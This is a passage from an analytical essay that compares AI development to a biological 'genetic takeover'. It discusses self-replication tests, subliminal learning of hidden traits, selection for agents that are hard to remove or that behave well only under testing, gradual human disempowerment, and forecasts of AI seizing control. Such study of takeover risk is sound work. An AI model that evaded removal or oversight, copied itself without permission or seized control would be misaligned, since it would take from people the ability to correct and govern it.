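Computer viruses were the nearest thing to such an organism in 1990. Farmer and Belin found that viruses had most of the properties on a list of eight properties of life, including self-reproduction and a stored description of themselves. But almost any random change broke a virus, so viruses evolved mainly when programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin also describe a NASA study of aluminium mines on the Moon that would build copies of themselves from local material. The study concluded that 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start the process, but nobody has built such a mine.

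Tim Tyler distinguishes newcomers that arise inside the organisms they later take over, like the nucleic acids in Cairns-Smith's clay organisms, from those with their own bodies, like a mining machine on the Moon. He thinks a newcomer with a separate body has fewer opportunities for symbiosis, so conflict is more likely and less information will probably pass from the old system to the new.

There is good reason to expect more conflict when a newcomer has its own body, because it can survive the death of its maker if it can get what it needs elsewhere. Nucleic acids that destroyed the clay too early would have died with it. Tyler adds, however, that it is often unclear where a body ends. An organism's phenotype can include things outside its skin, as a beaver's includes its dam, and machines arise within the human phenotype in this wider sense. They also share our power grids, mines and factories.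 An AI system that wrecked these while it still depended on them would harm itself, much as if it lived inside us.

Tyler is more optimistic about how much information would survive. In *Genetic Takeover* he argues that heritable information tends to move into better storage when it becomes available, and that DNA has serious disadvantages because it is slow to read, hard to edit and usable only in a narrow range of conditions. In *Enumerating genetic takeovers* he adds that machines routinely read information from one medium and write it to another. Nothing in the clay theory could do this, so future takeovers might lose much less information.

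This is true of the information but not necessarily of its effects. A computer can store a wolf's complete genome and copy it perfectly, but there will be no wolf unless someone uses the file to make one. RNA's sequences stayed useful after the change to DNA because cells kept copying them back into RNA. Similarly, a machine civilization would have to keep making wolves or people, or their genes would only be stored data.

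### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore proposed in a 2008 lecture that machines were giving rise to a third replicator, after genes and memes. In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) called it the teme, short for "technological meme", and later renamed it the "treme". She briefly defined it as information that machines copy, vary and select, in a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010).

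Blackmore previously used "meme" for both websites and spoken words because she could find no principled way to separate them. In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), she explains that she changed her mind because replicators evolve together with the machinery that copies them. DNA evolved with the cell, and on her account, human brains grew large because early people who were good at imitation did better once there was culture to imitate. If computers become the copying machinery, she expects the information they copy to evolve in new ways too.

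The shift from people to machines has been slow. Writing made memes last longer, but scribes still had to choose which texts to copy and copy them by hand. Printing presses took over the copying, while people continued to write and choose the books. As evidence that computers were beginning to vary and select memes, Blackmore cited search engines, which assemble a new set of pages for each request, and programs that recombined old texts.

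The NESS (2009) objected that the cycle was incomplete without humans, who gave the information its context and use. This was a fair description of search engines, and Blackmore largely agreed. She told one reader that the crucial step would come when artificial systems looked for information for their own purposes. She has since applied the idea to AI in her article "AI is already evolving beyond our control".

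Under Blackmore's definition, an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that its behavior depends on, are not fully temes if people decide which models to keep. This is so even though computers copy the weights perfectly and training changes them automatically. A news summary that one program writes, another ranks and a third rewrites would be a teme, even if it was trivial. Blackmore's third replicator is therefore whatever information circulates among machines without people choosing it, rather than culture as a whole or the AI system.

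A new replicator also does not have to displace the old one. People have had culture for tens of thousands of years and still have genes. Blackmore says each replicator builds on the products of the last, and she expects the human role to shrink but not necessarily to vanish. She suggests that humans might end up as little more than energy suppliers, like the bacteria that became mitochondria. Mitochondria survive in enormous numbers, but the cell's nucleus controls them. Moravec's takeover ends when machines no longer need people, whereas Blackmore's could leave people alive and necessary but with little control.

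### Whether the successor is culture or the AI system

Two imaginary cases show that what counts as a takeover depends on the choice of replicator. In the first, everyone moves into a computer by Moravec's method and no other intelligent machines exist. Human culture continues without DNA, so the takeover Moravec describes is complete, though no AI system has replaced anybody. In the second, self-copying mines spread across the Moon and then the Earth, and destroy everything else. A machine lineage has taken over, but all that remains of human culture is some knowledge of how to mine aluminium.

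If culture is the new replicator, the takeover began long before computers. Human brains produced culture, which was already spreading and carrying useful information when people learned from one another how to make fire. The remaining step is the replacement of the brains that carry it. If the AI system is the replicator, the process is only a few decades old, and how many of Cairns-Smith's stages it has reached is an open question.

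In the clay hypothesis, nucleic acids inherited no sequences from clay. Languages, proofs and recipes, however, can be copied from brains to computers, much as sequences could pass from RNA to DNA, so Moravec could expect much of what people value to survive. A lineage of AI systems might start with the same inheritance, since developers train language models on human writing, but it would not have to keep what it no longer used.

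The distinction also matters for anyone who wants to slow the process down. Switching off an AI system and deleting every copy of its weights would end that system's lineage, but it would do little to stop culture from moving into machines, because other software would carry the same information. Conversely, a country that kept its schools, newspapers and libraries in human hands could still lose control to an AI system that ran its factories and army.

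*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) compares natural, artificial and hybrid systems that process information. Its hybrids include the "humanbot", a person and an AI system, such as a language model, that learn from each other and are closely coupled but remain distinct agents. Such pairs make the boundary between human and machine harder to draw. If a person gets part of an idea from a chatbot, improves it and publishes it, and a later model learns from the result, both brains and computers have carried the idea. Similarly, organisms in the middle of a genetic takeover would depend on both the old and the new kinds of gene.

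Selection has so far worked strongly against cultures that destroy their carriers. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued that natural selection on genes keeps culture "on a leash", and Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, agree, though they compare culture to a big, clever dog. They regard culture as an adaptation that spread because it helped people survive and reproduce. Blackmore disagrees, and compares memes to a parasite that gradually became useful to its host. But she accepts that a sufficiently dangerous culture would kill its people and disappear with them.

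The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, passed on their beliefs, furniture designs and songs by attracting converts and adopting orphans. They depended on other people to have children, and the sect dwindled to a handful of members when recruits became scarce. A culture that could run on machines would not need recruits, so it could spread even if it led to no human births. The limit that both Blackmore and her opponents rely on would then no longer apply.

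### Whether ideas can replicate

These proposals assume that culture evolves in roughly the way genes do. Many researchers doubt it, and Blackmore admits that memetics, the study of memes, has never become a thriving science. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, is by a former firm believer in memes who lost faith after thinking about how culture actually changes.

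Liane Gabora, who studies creativity and cultural evolution, objects in *Ideas Are Not Replicators but Minds Are* (2004) that an idea does not contain coded instructions for assembling a copy of itself. When someone explains a joke to a friend, the friend builds a new version from what he already knows, so the joke has not copied itself even if the two versions are alike. Gabora thinks the replicator is a worldview, a person's whole connected network of ideas. She argues that it reproduces piecemeal and inaccurately as people talk, much as some theories say the first living things reproduced before the genetic code existed.

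Part of this disagreement is about what "replicator" means. A chain letter cannot copy itself either, but it still counts as a replicator if people copy it. The more important question is whether enough survives each retelling for selection to build on.

Selection does not require exact copying. Suppose the jugs in a town have handles 10 cm long on average, and the potters who attract all the apprentices make handles averaging 12 cm. The apprentices reproduce only half of the difference, so their handles average 11 cm. The town's pottery has changed, though no apprentice has copied a handle exactly. If the favoured potters in each generation make handles 2 cm longer than the current average, and their apprentices reproduce half of that difference, the average handle gets 1 cm longer every generation.

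If the apprentices' copies instead drift halfway back towards a fixed length, perhaps because 10 cm feels natural in the hand, the average rises to 11 cm, then 11.5 cm, and never gets past 12 cm. Evolution can therefore work with inaccurate copying, but change can stop accumulating if the errors always pull towards the same form. This is a problem for stories and beliefs, which people tend to reshape into forms that are easy to remember.

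In a related reply in 2002, Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd used mathematical models to show that a population can preserve a tradition accurately even if individuals copy badly. For example, if each of five people independently remembers a yes-or-no detail correctly 80% of the time, a learner who goes with the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Richerson and Boyd can therefore deny that cultural variants are replicators and still maintain that culture evolves.

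These replies defend cultural evolution better than they defend the meme. Gabora's objection also still has some force when applied to AI. A computer can copy a file exactly, but a language model that learns an idea in training usually reconstructs it when it writes, as a person would. However, a computer can also copy the model's weights without error, and these hold a network of connected information that is closer to a worldview than to a single idea. No person has been able to pass on a mind this way. If Gabora is right about what replicates in culture, the weights are a better candidate for the new replicator than the sentences the model produces.

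## Which conditions for a takeover AI systems now meet

Cairns-Smith's five stages describe nucleic acids inside a clay organism, but each has a counterpart for AI systems. The first stage, in which the old system makes the new one, is complete. People build the chips and data centres, and wrote nearly all the text from which the first language models learned. The later stages are harder to compare, partly because developers copy several different things.

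### Weights, code, data and methods

The most obvious thing AI developers copy is a model's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers. To serve more customers, a company loads the same file onto more chips, so a popular model runs as many identical copies. Developers also copy training data, the code that trains and runs models, and methods, or know-how about which designs and training procedures work.

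A model's weights can have a separate history from the code, data and methods used to make it. A developer who updates a model often starts from the old weights and trains them further. A much larger model usually has to start from random numbers, so it keeps none of the old weights, but it still inherits code, data and methods. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) counts this as inheritance, because developers shape each new model by reusing the designs and data that worked well. A family of AI models is therefore a little like Cairns-Smith's rope, which is continuous even though no single fibre runs its whole length.

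Methods also pass between rivals. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, a browser that uses the same underlying technology as its competitor Chrome. A company that loses a competition can thus help spread the winner's design.

Copying a model's weights takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second transfers them in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

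The copying is also far more accurate than in biology. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes a mutation rate of at most about one per 10 billion base pairs for cells with a nucleus. At one error per 10 billion bits, the copied model would have about 800 wrong bits. Computers normally avoid even these errors by checking each block of data and resending any that arrives damaged.

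But the file does nothing until it is loaded onto suitable chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights take up most of the memory of six chips. A data centre with 98,304 idle chips would have room for 16,384 copies. If every copy could produce another in 800 seconds, a single copy and its descendants would fill the data centre after 14 doublings, in just over three hours. Then growth would stop until somebody supplied more chips. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, the number of copies could also double every year, and a faster link would not increase that rate.

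Cairns-Smith's second stage requires the newcomer to be copied but not to copy itself, so AI models have reached it. People chose which models to develop and release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Researchers have also tested whether models could copy themselves without permission or help. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides this ability into 20 kinds of task. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of copying itself without help. The best model, given ten attempts, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only nine in their hardest versions. Those models are now well out of date, so the results are better evidence of what AI could do in early 2025 than of what it can't do now. Even a model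 that passed every test would still depend on people to build and power the computers it copied itself onto.

### How models vary and inherit

Perfect copying preserves what a model has learned but produces no variation for natural selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear where the mutations in AI evolution would come from. The mutations could be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. In current practice, nearly all come from training.

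Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Suppose a hospital and a law firm download the same model, and each fine-tunes it on its own documents. The two descendants have most of their knowledge in common but differ in their writing style and in the details they respond to. If other firms prefer the law firm's version and build on it, its peculiarities spread, including some that nobody intended or knew about.

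In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is often larger. The student may receive none of the teacher's weights. It learns more like the apprentice potters who learned to make handles by watching, but it can study millions of examples. Something similar happens by accident when a developer gathers training text from the internet, since much of that text now comes from other companies' models. A model can therefore have many parents, some unknown to the people who trained it.

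Boudry and Friederich think this mixing weakens natural selection, because an improvement that every lineage can borrow gives no lineage a lasting advantage. This is true of whole models but less true of the traits that pass between them. Bacteria of different species exchange antibiotic resistance genes, and those genes spread well in hospitals whichever species carries them. Likewise, a training method that every company adopts has succeeded as a replicator, even if it gave no company a lead.

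A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, "Subliminal Learning", showed that a model can also inherit a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", and then had it continue sequences of numbers like 845, 778, 982. The resulting data did not mention cats, but a student model fine-tuned on these numbers alone sometimes picked up the obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

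The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. Another group later found it in a small Gemma model from Google. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student had different base models, the general-purpose models that developers turn into more specialised ones.

That restriction suggests that passing on the trait depends on the models sharing their starting weights. If two models start with the same weights, training one to match the other's answers on any subject tends to pull its weights towards the other's, which can change its behaviour on other subjects too. Training on the numbers doesn't have this effect if the models start with different weights. A preference could therefore spread unnoticed among closely related models, but probably wouldn't reach a rival's models in this way.

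*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the experiment is better evidence about one technique than about training in general. This is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But LoRA is very common, so even then, many models could inherit something nobody would find by reading their training data.

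The third stage requires useful traits to be inherited, not just trivial ones like a preference for cats. AI models inherit many useful traits from earlier versions, such as the ability to write working code. That ability strongly affects how many people use a model and how much its developer invests in that line of models. AI has therefore reached the third stage too, though so far people have done most of the selecting.

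### How much AI contributes to its successors

In the fourth stage, the new replicator takes over the old system's functions one at a time. The most important functions here are those that produce the next generation of AI, and the clearest figures are for writing code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the result. Engineers working with AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

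*Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, found no significant acceleration of Google's AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

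The 75% and the 88% are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer decides what a program should do and an AI system writes every line, the change is both AI-written and human-steered. Writing code has moved to AI much faster than deciding what to write, and only about 12% of changes needed neither steering nor a contribution from a person.

A large gain in one task can also make little difference to a whole project. Suppose coding takes up 20% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding six times faster. Coding then takes about 3% of the original time, so the whole project takes only about 17% less time. Even instant coding would save no more than 20%. Most of the remaining time might go on training runs, or on waiting for chips and debating which experiment to try next.

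Six weeks later, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) adds that he ruled out withdrawing human oversight completely, so that systems more capable than people would not get out of control.

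Both accounts may be right. AI might help a laboratory release more models without making its best ones improve any faster, and Google's use of AI may also have changed since the October report. But that report is based on measurements, while the interview apparently offered none, and the head of a laboratory has commercial reasons to describe its progress as self-reinforcing. The measurements therefore deserve more weight as a description of where Google stood in October, though Kavukcuoglu's remarks are better evidence of where the company thinks it is going.

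The fourth stage is therefore under way but far from complete. As with the clay genes, the number of functions AI has taken over is a poor guide to how soon this stage will finish, because that depends on how hard the remaining functions are. If humans only approve code changes, AI could take over that role quickly, but it might take much longer to replace humans who notice when a whole project is a mistake.

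### The physical work that remains

In the fifth stage, the new system runs without the old one, and AI systems are nowhere near this. Moravec thought machines would have to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Progress in AI research is mainly relevant to improvement, while maintenance and reproduction also require mines, factories and power stations.

Parts of chip-making are already highly automated. In a modern factory, software directs carriers on overhead tracks that move silicon wafers from machine to machine. People still build the factory, which takes years, and install and repair the equipment. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make, with parts from thousands of suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, employs more than 80,000 people. A list of the tasks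 that robots perform inside its factories would leave out nearly all of the human work that chip-making depends on.

The power supply also depends on human labour. A few operators can run a large plant from a control room, and software already balances much of the supply, but people still have to clear fallen trees from power lines and wind the copper in replacement transformers. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, though a few with their own solar panels and batteries might last until something important broke.

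Robots do some of the work of making robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has for many years run factories in which robots assemble other robots with hardly anyone present. The final assembly is automatic, but the motors, bearings and chips come from elsewhere. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. Many of these robots stand in one place and repeat a task such as welding, so they are little use for irregular work such as clearing a fallen tree.

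In the example of the trillion-parameter model, the number of copies doubled in 13 minutes, so AI's information can multiply several hundred thousand times as fast as the robots. This gap is unusual for a replicator. A bacterium's genes and body, for example, multiply together because each new cell contains both. An AI model's weights can multiply almost without limit, but the robots that would serve as its body multiply only as fast as humans build them.

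AI may well shorten the time needed to build an industrial system that can run without people. It already helps to design chips, and better software could make robots useful for repairs and construction. But faster design would not speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete, and the first general-purpose repair robots would have to come from factories that people run. The system would also depend on people until every part of it was in place. The self-copying Moon mine that Farmer and Belin described would need to make far less than the present chip industry does, and even that remains unbuilt.

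### Natural selection or domestication

Whether AI systems will become independent also depends on how selection shapes them in the meantime. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, all of which AI models meet, as fine-tuning alone shows. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and competition between companies and between countries could make it a dominant force in AI development.

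By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. For example, a company might have two AI agents, one that is easy to switch off and one that its daily operations depend on. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives, even if neither has any goal of surviving.

Hendrycks also imagines a company that tells its agents "don't break the law" and a rival that tells them "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. If this wins them business, others will copy them. This can happen even if nobody prefers dishonest agents, as long as buyers choose agents by their results.

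Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions cover both blind selection, in which no one chooses what survives, and deliberate selection by people. Blind selection usually favours selfishness, but dog breeders have selected for obedience for thousands of years, and a dog that bites its owner may not be allowed to breed. They argue that Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

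Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Sheep are domesticated because farmers decide which ones breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich note that this does not make the models safe, since an army might want lethal machines, just as some breeders want vicious dogs.

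They also doubt that competition has to erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and partly because governments regulate the industry. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs helped to bankrupt the company, which in evolutionary terms means that carelessness reduced its fitness.

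Boudry and Friederich discuss two limits of this comparison. AI has far more uses than an aircraft, so regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and engineers don't understand the inside of a neural network as they understand a wing. In reply, they point out that breeders worked for centuries without knowing what a gene was, but they also mention that those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Another difference is that an air crash is hard to hide, whereas an agent that quietly makes itself difficult to replace may look like a good product to the company that uses it.

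Hendrycks had anticipated the objection about breeders. In his view, people who seem to choose freely are often doing what competition requires, so there is little point in separating their choices from natural selection. A company that breeds out a profitable trait may lose to one that keeps it. It may also be too late to select against a trait once people depend on the systems that have it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

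Whether agents that are hard to remove become more common depends on how strongly humans select against them. Suppose that each year companies keep 90% of their hard-to-remove agents and 80% of their easy-to-remove ones, and that new agents are copies of the survivors in the same proportions. The ratio of hard-to-remove to easy-to-remove agents then grows by a factor of 1.125 a year, and hard-to-remove agents go from 10% of the total to 50% in about 19 years. If safety reviewers also withdraw more than one in nine of the surviving hard-to-remove agents each year, the share of these agents falls instead.

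Modest pressure from people could therefore be enough, which supports Boudry and Friederich, but only if reviewers can recognise the agents they are looking for. Agents of a kind that reviewers miss keep spreading at the original rate and eventually make up most of those left. Hendrycks makes a similar point about AI systems that understand how people are testing them and can behave well until the test ends.

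Boudry and Friederich find this last argument close to circular, because a system that hides its selfish goals must already have some. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. This criticism is fair if deception is meant to explain how selfishness first arises, but it is much weaker against the agent that is merely hard to remove, which has nothing to hide and doesn't need to understand its situation.

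The evidence from 2025 and 2026 leaves little doubt that AI models vary, inherit and spread at different rates, which neither side disputes. For now, Google's figures favour the domestication view, in which people control AI's reproduction, because people steered or contributed to most code changes. Kavukcuoglu says that oversight will stay. But the trend is towards less human control. When Boudry and Friederich wrote that people fully controlled the reproduction of AI systems, their example of a current model was GPT-4, and AI has since taken over much of the coding that goes into a new model.

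Subliminal Learning shows that developers can breed a trait into a model without being able to see it in the training data. A developer who read every number in that data would have found no mention of cats. The developer could still have discovered the trait by testing the student, as a shepherd can judge a lamb without reading its DNA, but only by asking the right question. The experiment provides no evidence on whether selection favours selfishness, because an obsession with cats didn't help the student to spread. Hendrycks depends most on that premise, and it has the least evidence behind it. Testing it would require a record of which systems companies kept over many generations, and whether they kept them because they were useful or because they were hard to get rid of.

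The two sides agree about what would happen if human control ended altogether. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They think AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would become dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives. They add that very intelligent systems might prefer to plan their own evolution, like the giraffe that edits its offspring's genes. Selection would then no longer be blind, but people would not regain control.

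The newcomer in a genetic takeover need not be selfish. In Cairns-Smith's account, nucleic acids spread by helping the clay. Even if Boudry and Friederich are right that people will keep selecting AI systems for being useful and obedient, those systems could take over one function after another, because people hand over work to systems that are useful and obedient.

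## What the model implies for human disempowerment

If people keep handing over work to useful, obedient AI systems, eventually nothing important may depend on people. A national tax office with 1,000 staff might first use an AI system to draft letters and clear a backlog. Later the system might also check returns, answer the telephone and decide appeals, with taxpayers happier after every change. A staff strike would have left the government short of money within weeks at the start, but it would make no difference once the system did everything. The government would have gained at each step and the AI system would have done only what officials asked, but the staff would have lost their influence over how the country collects its taxes.

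On Cairns-Smith's account, clay lost its genetic role in the same way, without hostility and through changes that each helped the clay organisms. If most institutions changed as the tax office did, humans would be disempowered, meaning that they would lose effective influence over their own future, whether or not they survived.

People's influence need not shrink in proportion to the work they do. Suppose only ten of 1,000 staff remain, and only they can authorise payments. A strike by those ten would do as much damage as a strike by all 1,000 once did, much as an organism that needs clay for only one of its 100 functions would still die without it. Humans could therefore keep a lot of power until very late and then lose it quickly. In the meantime, though, the ten remaining staff would hold that power, and the other 990 people would depend on their goodwill.

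### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using genetic takeover. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people a good deal of what they want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that it matters more that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever existed without it.

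Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee and ship it across the world because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people that purchasing power. Companies would still have good reasons to hand work over to AI, since a firm that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work, because students and employers have little reason to invest in a skill that a machine may soon have.

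States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Even a dictator has to keep soldiers reasonably content because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army would remove that limit.

The oil states are the best evidence in the paper because they show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. But Norway doesn't fit the pattern. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that well-established institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. Norway is an imperfect test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work and to staff the state.

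The need for human carriers has so far restrained culture too. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines instead. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

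People could use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could relieve poverty, but it would also make citizens depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer need their taxes and so would have less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits lobbying for more of it.

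In the biological model, an institution corresponds to the organism, human work to the clay genes, and AI to the nucleic acids. The organism survives the takeover and may do better than ever, so a booming economy is poor evidence that people still have influence over it. Rising wages can be poor evidence too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines do part of the work, then collapse before machines do all of it.

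### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, agrees that most people could lose power like this but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, the income from factories and computers still goes to their human owners. An owner can let an AI system invest without supervision and still keep the profits, so competition does not obviously push anyone to let machines own property. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between these easily copied workers might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

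Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical reason for doubt from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership can also become less important without any confiscation. Suppose AI-run companies that effectively own themselves start with 1% of the world's capital and reinvest all their profits, so their capital grows by 10% a year. People own the other 99% but spend some of their returns, so their capital grows by 6% a year. After about 124 years, people's share falls to half of the world's capital, though they are more than 1,300 times as rich as at the start.

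Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people prosper while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The example shows how relative disempowerment could happen, but it starts by assuming that some capital is already outside human control, an assumption Davidson questions. Capital could leave human control if owners stopped exercising any control over companies they legally owned. People also keep their property only as long as a state enforces their rights to it.

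Davidson's other main objection is that he sees no reason for the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most important governments to compete so fiercely that they all lose power. Truthful AI systems would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He makes an exception for misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their users do not want. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

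This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but everyone outside the few dozen would still lose it. A taxpayer who is no longer needed loses influence whether an AI system or its owner makes the decisions. Davidson accepts this and regards gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way to think about the other two dangers.

He also builds the most convincing version of the argument he can, and finds it more persuasive than he expected. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. People who let AI systems do as they like get ahead of their neighbours, and they come to believe this is fine because people like ideas that justify what they already do. They choose AI advisers that play down the loss. Some people still want the truth, but they use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy.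 Everyone who goes along gains relative to other people, while humanity as a whole loses.

Davidson thinks a slow loss of control would leave time to understand the problem, with help from AI. People could then plausibly deal with it if they recognise the early signs and can still act on them. But the early signs may be hard to recognise, because a competitor with a steady advantage spends about half of its rise as a tiny minority. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the usual means of correction to weaken, because voters, courts and newspapers would be losing influence too. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but knows of no good solution.

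### An abrupt seizure of control

AI systems might also seize control before people hand it over. When Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he said the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes three lectures he gave in Toronto that November. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and that even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

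In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that the industry would build superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if it didn't slow down.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects very rapid change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Without a substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues expect 2027 to bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65%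 chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

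These numbers cover more than one event. Someone could accept the forecast for 2027 and still expect people to keep such systems under control, which is why Christiano's figure for takeover is much lower than his figure for superintelligence. The evidence for acceleration comes largely from one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and in October Google reported that its own research had not accelerated significantly. But even Erdil's date is only 14 years away, which is very little time for schools, courts and elections to adapt.

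In one respect, the biological model supports the gradual route. AI systems still need people for chips and electricity, as nucleic acids once needed clay, so destroying people too early would be self-defeating. However, this dependence gives an AI system a reason to keep people working, but not to leave them in charge. After the Normans conquered England in 1066, peasants went on growing the food their conquerors needed, but within twenty years Normans and their allies had replaced nearly all the great English landowners. An AI system that needed power stations would likewise have a reason to keep their operators alive, but not necessarily anyone else.

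The model can teach us little else about a sudden AI takeover because nucleic acids could not plan, conceal intentions or wait for a good moment. Forterre's proposal that viruses introduced DNA is a closer parallel, since DNA would have spread by getting past the host's defences, but the viruses would have done this without intent. Whether an AI system would try to seize control depends on the goals it acquired in training and on how well people can check them, and a comparison with molecules can't answer either question.

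The two routes can also combine. If a government has already put AI systems in charge of its payments, police and drones, seizing control takes far fewer steps. Which danger is likely to come first depends on the forecast. If Erdil's dates are right, institutions would have more than a decade to hand over their functions. If Christiano's are right, a seizure could come before most institutions had started. Mowshowitz thinks faster disasters may well happen first, and that gradual disempowerment would still threaten a world that survived them.

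### What people can do that clay could not

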